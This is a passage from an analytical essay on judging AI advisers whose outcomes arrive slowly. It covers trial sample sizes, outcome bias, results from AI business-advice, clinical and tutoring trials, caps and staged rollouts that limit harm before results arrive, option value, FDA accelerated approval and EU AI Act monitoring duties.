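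Researchers also lose results when companies close or stop answering surveys. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI tutor for GCSE science in which 929 students took the first test but 644 took the second. The control group lost 33.2% of its students and the tutored group 27.7%. The trial understates the tutor's benefit if the extra students who left the control group were mostly weak, and overstates it if they were mostly strong.

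### Judging a decision by its luck

Knowing how a decision turned out changes how people judge it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of decisions and their results, such as a doctor's choice to perform a risky heart operation and how it turned out. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good, even though the decision-maker knew the same things in both cases. When asked, students said the outcome should not count.

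A single result carries only a little information about an adviser's quality. Suppose strategic decisions succeed 35% of the time with a good adviser and 30% of the time with a useless one. If the two are equally likely at the start, the probability that the adviser is good rises to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30), or 54%, after one success and falls to 48% after one failure. An evaluator who condemns the adviser's reasoning after one failure is mostly reacting to luck, and training on that judgement changes the adviser in response to luck. Reviewers can avoid this by scoring the reasoning before they learn the result.

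Vivid successes can also mislead. Michigan Public interviewed a clinician in Nairobi who had heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited an AI tool that checks her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. She may well be right about the tool, but nobody can repeat the visit without it, and a patient misdiagnosed because of it would be harder for a reporter to find.

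### How many decisions a trial needs

Telling a success rate of 35% from one of 30% takes a large trial. The usual formula for the number of decisions in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the advice and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 30% and 35%, n is 7.84 × 0.4375/0.0025, or about 1,370. An organisation that randomises 40 strategic decisions a year would need about 68 years to fill both groups, and would then have to wait for the last results. A surrogate index might shorten that final wait, but not the 68 years needed to make enough decisions.

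Large effects are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% would take about 90 decisions per group, or four and a half years. But if managers followed only half of the advice, a rise of 5 points would shrink to 2.5, and detecting it would take about 270 years instead of 68.

### Business advice in Kenya

Researchers have run a few trials that randomised AI advice and then waited for real results. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) worked with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half could ask a GPT-4-based adviser any question through WhatsApp. The other half received a business training guide, to control for the benefit of simply getting some help. Only one owner mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business.

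The owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the trial and four in roughly the first two months after it began. Almost all (97%) completed all four later surveys, so missing results are a small concern. Otis and colleagues found no detectable average effect. They estimated it at 0.05 standard deviations with one way of limiting extreme values and −0.01 with another.

The average hid a difference between weaker and stronger businesses, which the researchers had planned in advance to look for. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser made businesses that had been performing poorly do nearly 10% worse. Those that had been performing well may have done over 15% better, though this estimate is less certain.

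Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked the AI adviser similar questions and got similar advice, averaging about two dozen suggestions per owner, but they acted on different suggestions. Among owners of weaker businesses, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and access to the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Owners of stronger businesses more often made changes specific to their businesses. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* mentions an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

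Random assignment makes it likely that the adviser caused the extra price cuts and advertising, but it does not prove that those changes caused the losses, because owners chose which suggestions to follow and may also have changed other things. A developer that retrained on the average result would have found nothing to correct. If the developer had instead rewarded whatever advice came before higher profits, it might have credited the adviser for results that were due to the owners' ability.

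The trial also lasted only two months, which was too short to tell whether a discount that loses money at first brings in customers who stay.

### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

The tool that the Nairobi clinician praised is AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its clinics. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and gives a green, yellow or red response. The clinician has to acknowledge a red response before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Most of the researchers were from Penda or OpenAI, and the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

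Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the AI tool. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the notes, the reductions were larger, at 19% and 22%, so a developer using it as the evaluator would have thought the tool more effective than the doctors did. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

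A later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured what happened to patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed each for 14 days. The results appeared in June 2026, nearly a year after the last patient enrolled.

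Experts again preferred the notes of clinicians with the tool, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher for those clinicians. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

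The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. The raw percentages therefore partly reflect differences between clinics. A developer that trained on them would have penalized the tool slightly for an effect that was probably zero or mildly beneficial.

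The trial was also too small to detect an effect of this size. By the formula above, detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per group, more than twice as many as the trial had. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital stays, could take more than 100,000.

Clinicians often did not act on the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. Clinicians with the tool also worked alongside colleagues without it and could pass on what they learned. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of consistently following the advice.

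### Three tutoring trials with different answers

Schools and universities can randomise far more people than most companies can, and tests give them clear results. Even so, three trials reported in 2026 had conflicting findings. The table gives their main effects in standard deviations. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| Trial | Units assigned at random | Length | Effect |
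|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, school mathematics | 48 classrooms | 8 weeks | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, school mathematics | 53 year groups | 2 school years | +0.06 to +0.08 per year |
| US university, many subjects | 30 instructors | 1 semester | −0.37 |

In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested lessons in which teachers set the goals, pairs of students worked with Google's Gemini model, and the class then discussed what it had learned. The trial enrolled 1,763 students, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. Because the trial tested the whole lesson format, it cannot separate Gemini's effect from the effects of the tablets, the pair work or the teachers' preparation. Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro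 for the last three weeks, and the final test cannot show how much each version contributed.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied students in remedial mathematics sessions at 18 schools. Some year groups used Khan Academy's practice software with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, while the others had their usual lessons. The gains were about what earlier research would predict from the software alone. The median student sent Khanmigo no messages on two-thirds of practice days, so Oreopoulos and Low think the extra practice probably produced most of the gain.

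They also estimate a gain of 0.14 for a student who took part for a full year. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to anchor on this number. It is a reasonable estimate of what the programme does for students who stay in it, but it still combines the effects of the software and the tutor.

To separate them, researchers have to randomise the AI part alone. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) did this with more than 6,000 students in the same Tennessee district, giving some students practice software with AI help and others the same software without it. Oreopoulos and Low describe the effect on a test one week later as positive, but small and imprecise.

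The university result is the hardest to explain. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave half of the instructors a chatbot that could draw on their course materials. Between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the chatbot. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. Students also took part less in online course activities.

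But Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever used the chatbot. If the whole effect came from those students, they would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations on average, which is too large to be believable because it would take a middling student almost to the bottom of the class. The chatbot might have changed how instructors taught or how other students behaved, but with only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could also produce a large gap. Having 2,379 students in the trial does not solve this problem, because an instructor's strictness affects all of their students.

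These trials tested different tools, students and ways of teaching, so their results do not contradict each other. The results give a developer little guidance on whether to reward a particular explanation or hint, because the final test in each trial measured the combined effect of months of teaching.

### When nobody can randomise

A company may refuse to have its access to AI advice on closing a factory decided at random. It can still log who asked, what information the AI had, which model version it used, what the AI recommended and why, and what the company did. The developer can then compare results at similar companies that made different choices. This comparison works only if similar companies sometimes chose differently and the logs include everything that affected both the choice and the result.

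Language models can supply some of that variation, because they usually generate text partly at random. Suppose the logged probabilities for an adviser's answer to a certain question are 80% for "drop the product" and 20% for "keep it". The developer can weight each result by one divided by the probability of the answer given, so that a "keep" counts 5 times and a "drop" 1.25 times. The comparison is then fair even though the adviser favoured one answer, provided that the probabilities are right and clients do not keep asking until they get the answer they want. This method cannot be used to evaluate options the adviser never recommends.

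Logged reasons also let people check the predictions behind the advice. If the adviser wrote that most customers would switch to the company's other products within 90 days, someone can check whether they did, even though the effect on total profit remains unknown.

A company with many branches can introduce the adviser in stages. Suppose average profit in the first branches rises from $200,000 to $230,000, while in branches still waiting it rises from $180,000 to $200,000. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or $10,000. This assumes that both groups would have grown by the same amount without the adviser. If head office started with branches that had just come through an unusually bad year, those branches would probably have recovered more than the others anyway, and the estimate would be too high. Choosing the order at random avoids this. The last branches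 also have to wait at least as long as the outcome delay, or there will be no comparison group left when the first results arrive.

Some clients may never get the adviser, perhaps because a regulator has not approved it in their country. They can serve as a held-out group if both groups would have fared alike without the adviser, and if the clients who use it do not affect those who don't. Both assumptions become less plausible as the delay grows. Over two years, the held-out clients may lose customers to those using the adviser, or buy a rival's AI system.

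Pooling results across organisations addresses the shortage of decisions. If 50 companies each randomised 40 decisions a year, they would reach the 2,740 decisions in about 17 months instead of 68 years. They would have to define success the same way, and the advice would have to mean much the same thing in each company. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) pooled classes and compared their exam results with those of earlier classes. It found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. But the instructors had designed their own AI tools, so the average does not show which tools worked. An average can also hide harm to some users, as the Kenyan business trial shows.

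Pooling helps less if each company gets advice on all its decisions or on none, because decisions in one company share managers, customers and luck. If the results of any two decisions in the same company have a correlation of 0.05, then 50 companies provide less information than 1,000 independent decisions, however many decisions each company makes. At that correlation, the trial would need at least 138 companies. Randomising individual decisions within each company removes most of this problem, but managers may then apply what they learned from one piece of advice to decisions they were meant to make without advice.

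### Decisions that happen only once

None of these methods can settle whether one particular decision was right. Suppose a government follows an AI adviser's recommendation to raise the retirement age, and unemployment among older people rises over the next five years. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that country if the retirement age had stayed the same. Economists can estimate it from a weighted average of other countries that had followed a similar path until then, but this assumes that the average would have continued to match the country without the change. A banking crisis in the country, or a pension reform in one of the others, could make the estimate wrong, and a single case gives no way to average out such errors.

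Past decisions can narrow the range of plausible answers. A central bank can use the average delay that Havranek and Rusnak found to estimate when a rate rise will lower prices, but it cannot work out whether raising rates in a particular month was right. A strategy that an AI system has just invented would have no such average.

A developer that scored the retirement advice as good or bad after five years would therefore be training partly on whatever else had happened to the economy. The developer could still score specific predictions, such as the adviser's forecast that 20% of people would delay retirement. If only 5% did, the forecast was wrong, even if nobody ever learns whether the reform was a mistake.

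## Limiting the decisions made before results arrive

A developer that cannot find errors sooner can still limit how many decisions its system makes before the results arrive.

### Setting a cap

Suppose the developer settles on a loss budget, B, the most it will let clients lose before it corrects a flaw. If each flawed recommendation costs c and the correction latency is L days, the adviser can make at most

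B / (c × L)

recommendations a day. With a budget of $3 million and a loss of $500 per recommendation, the cap is about 430 a day when the latency is 14 days and 20 a day when it is 300. The flawed business adviser made 2,000 a day, so the stricter cap would remove 99% of its work.

The developer has to guess c before anyone has found the flaw. If the real loss is $5,000 per recommendation, the same cap allows a loss of $30 million.

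The latency also depends on the cap, because under a lower cap the adviser takes longer to produce the roughly 25,000 results needed to detect the $500 flaw. The table's figures are based on a 270-day wait for results and exclude retraining time.

| Recommendations | Day the flaw becomes detectable | Total by then | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 a day | 283 | 566,000 | $283 million |
| 200 a day | 395 | 79,000 | $40 million |
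| 20 a day | 1,520 | 30,400 | $15 million |
| 2,000 a day for 13 days, then none | 283 | 26,000 | $13 million |

Cutting the rate from 2,000 to 200 decisions a day delays finding the flaw by less than four months and avoids most of the loss. The short burst does better still, since it finds the flaw as early as full deployment. But its results all come from the same two weeks, so they may not hold in another season or market. Clients also have no adviser for the next nine months.

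*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how companies adopt AI, makes a similar case for pilots. A company that only waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about using AI in its own work. Running a pilot costs something, but the company learns how to use the system before it commits.

None of these schedules stays within $3 million, because 25,000 flawed recommendations cost $12.5 million however the developer spaces them. Finding a larger flaw costs less. If a flaw loses $5,000 per recommendation, about 250 results are enough to detect it, at a cost of $1.25 million. A small pilot therefore protects clients mainly against large flaws, and the developer has to look for small ones in other ways, such as checking the adviser's reasoning.

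### Staged rollout

Software companies often release a new version to a few users before releasing it to everyone. Suppose the adviser serves 1% of clients in its first week, 10% in its second and all of them from the third. By day 270, when the first result arrives, the adviser has made about 514,000 recommendations instead of 540,000. This schedule catches errors that appear within days but does almost nothing to limit the harm from errors that take months to appear.

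To catch slow errors, the developer has to wait for the results of each stage before starting the next. If it fears a loss of up to $5,000 per recommendation and will risk $3 million at each stage, it can start with 600 recommendations. Even if those clients do exactly as well as 600 similar clients without the advice, the advice could still be causing a loss of up to about $2,300 per recommendation that doesn't show in the results because of chance. The next stage can therefore have about 1,300 recommendations. If the two groups' results stay equal, the third and fourth stages can have about 2,400 and 3,600. The four stages take three years and include about 7,900 recommendations, which the full system would make in four days. The developer could expand faster if clients with the advice did clearly better.

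A company that keeps some branches on its old practice can compare clients who get the advice with clients who don't. It also limits how far a flaw can spread, and still has staff who know how to make the decisions if it has to withdraw the adviser.

### Making each mistake less costly

A company can also choose actions it can undo. Instead of scrapping a product line, it could stop production for a year and keep the machinery and the engineers. If restarting would recover 80% of the loss from a wrong recommendation, c falls from $500 to $100 and the cap rises from 20 to 100 a day. This helps only if the company can still restart when the results arrive. If the results take nine months, keeping the engineers for six is not enough.

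*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs one way and so any loss is in a sense irreversible. A developer would do better to estimate how hard each action would be to undo than to sort actions into reversible and irreversible.

Using several different advisers can keep one model's error from affecting every decision. When one adviser made the same $500 error on all 600,000 decisions, the total was $300 million. If the decisions are divided among four advisers whose errors are unrelated and as likely to help clients as to hurt them, the typical total falls to $150 million. If the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because the models learned from mostly the same text, the total falls only to about $250 million. Clients can also notice a worse adviser more easily by comparing the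 advisers' results. But if all four have the harmful $500 flaw, clients lose as much as they would with one.

### The value of waiting

A company with only one factory cannot test closing it on a small scale first. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that when a decision like this is irreversible and better information is on the way, waiting can have a value that an ordinary cost-benefit calculation leaves out.

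Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument for a piece of land that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Write B₁(0) for the benefit of preserving it in the first period. B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing it, which depend on an unknown fact θ. If the owner will learn θ before the second period, holding off now is worth

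B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

An ordinary cost-benefit sum uses only the averages:

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The difference between them is the option value, which Fisher proves is never negative. An owner who learns θ can always make the same choice as before, and will sometimes make a better one.

Suppose an AI adviser recommends permanently closing a product line. Using the factory for something else would earn $1 million a year. The existing line will earn $0.8 million this year, and next year it will earn either $1.8 million (a 40% chance) or $0.2 million (60%). The company has three sensible options:

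- Closing the line now earns $2 million over the two years.
- Keeping it this year and closing it next year, whatever happens, earns $1.8 million.
- Keeping it this year and deciding once next year's demand is clear earns an average of 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 1, or $2.12 million.

Closing the line now looks better if the calculation leaves out the chance to learn. The option value, the difference between the last two options, is $320,000, which is more than the $200,000 the company gives up by waiting.

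The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delaying a decision gains nothing if no information arrives in the meantime. If the company needed two years to learn about demand, it would know no more when deciding next year than it does today, and closing the line now would be better. Waiting can itself cause irreversible harm, as when a government postpones action on global warming.

In this example, the company learns about demand just by keeping the line open. A flaw in an AI adviser may appear only if people use it. Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that this can justify adopting AI faster. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm by the end of the first period equals the share of possible uses that have adopted AI.

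Suppose fully adopting a technology brings $1 of benefit per period but has a 40% chance of also causing $3 of damage, and next period's results count for 90% as much as this period's. Full adoption loses an average of $0.20 in the first period. If society can then drop the technology if it proves harmful, the 60% chance that it is safe adds an average of $0.54, so full adoption is worthwhile. If society cannot reverse adoption, it should not adopt the technology at all. With a 30% chance of damage, society should adopt the technology fully if adoption is reversible and limit adoption to about 59% if it is not.

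Slow outcomes weaken the case for expanding a system's use quickly, because wider use does not make each result arrive sooner. The adviser that made 2,000 recommendations a day exposed clients to seven times the loss of the one that made 200, yet its flaw appeared less than four months earlier.

### Accelerated approval of drugs

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions before the final results are in. The drug must improve an early indicator, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and the manufacturer must then run a trial to confirm that benefit.

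Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* covers these approvals up to the end of 2025, excluding vaccines and gene therapies. Manufacturers had confirmed a benefit for 60%, were still running trials for 26%, and had lost or given up approval for 14%. The median time to confirmation fell from 46 months in 1992–2014 to 34 months in 2015–2025. Some of that drop may appear only because the later median does not yet include recent drugs with slow trials. For drugs approved since 2021, the expected median is 47 months.

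Removing a drug that failed often took longer. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers 167 approved uses of cancer drugs, 31 of which had been withdrawn by August 2024. Withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years if a confirmatory trial was already running when the FDA approved the drug, and 7.3 years if not. Confirmation was also faster when the trial was already running, at 2.8 years compared with 5.6, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. Manufacturers may start trials early for the drugs they trust most, which could explain part of the difference. Another plausible reason, given in Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, is that patients have less incentive to join a trial once they can get the drug without it.

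In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require that trials be under way before approval and gave it a faster way to withdraw drugs, but delays continue. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue confirmation requirements in January 2026. The typical one was less than five months late, though one was almost five years late.

Patients have also benefited from getting drugs earlier. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average. This is a strong argument for acting on early indicators when patients are dying and have few alternatives, but a much weaker one for an adviser on product lines, whose clients can carry on as before.

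The FDA's approach would need changes to work for AI. Accelerated approval does not limit how many patients take a drug while its trial is running, so an AI version would need to add a limit on users. A drug also stays the same throughout its trial, while AI companies usually retire a model long before a three-year trial could end. A developer would therefore have to test something that lasts longer, such as its method of training models to give a certain kind of advice. It should also recruit the comparison group before putting the adviser on general sale, since clients who can buy it have little reason to go without.

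### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release by collecting and analysing data on their performance throughout each system's lifetime. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as deaths.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists 2 August 2026 as the date both duties began to apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and the main requirements for them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless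 their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The monitoring duty has therefore formally started but probably binds few systems yet. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

Lifetime monitoring could catch some slow harms, such as loans that go bad two years after a credit system approves them. But a provider that replaces its system every year may have stopped monitoring the old one by the time the results arrive. Incident reporting is less likely to help, because a $500 loss is not a serious incident however often it happens, and someone has to connect the harm to the AI system. Most advice on business strategy or research directions is outside the high-risk category. The Act also does not limit how many decisions a system can make while its results are pending.

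### What waiting costs

If the adviser is sound, a cap only deprives clients of good advice. Suppose sound advice is worth $200 per recommendation. Capping the adviser at 20 recommendations a day instead of 2,000 then costs clients about $119 million over 300 days. If the adviser has the flaw that loses $500 per recommendation, the same cap saves them $297 million. On average, the cap saves money only if the chance of a flaw is above about 29%. A client that could not survive the larger loss might reasonably want the cap even if the chance were lower.

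Competitors may not wait for results. If a cautious developer serves 1% of the market and a rival serves everyone else, almost all clients are exposed to the rival's mistakes. The cautious developer also has little to offer clients in return for the wait, because clients cannot yet tell whose advice is better. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that society does best to adopt a risky new technology gradually while learning about its dangers, but that companies will not adopt it at the right pace if others bear part of the damage.

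A regulator could set one cap for the whole market on how fast a technology expands. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a company that knows more than the regulator, takes more risk than society would like, and cannot scale its technology back down. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself, using only its own information, then makes that pace the upper limit and revises it as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better outcome in the worst case. The company can still go more slowly, and may want to if it learns of a danger before the regulator does.

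When outcomes are slow to appear, the regulator also has to wait for its evidence. If it starts with a low limit, that limit could stay in place for years even if the technology is safe, and companies in countries without a limit could take the market.
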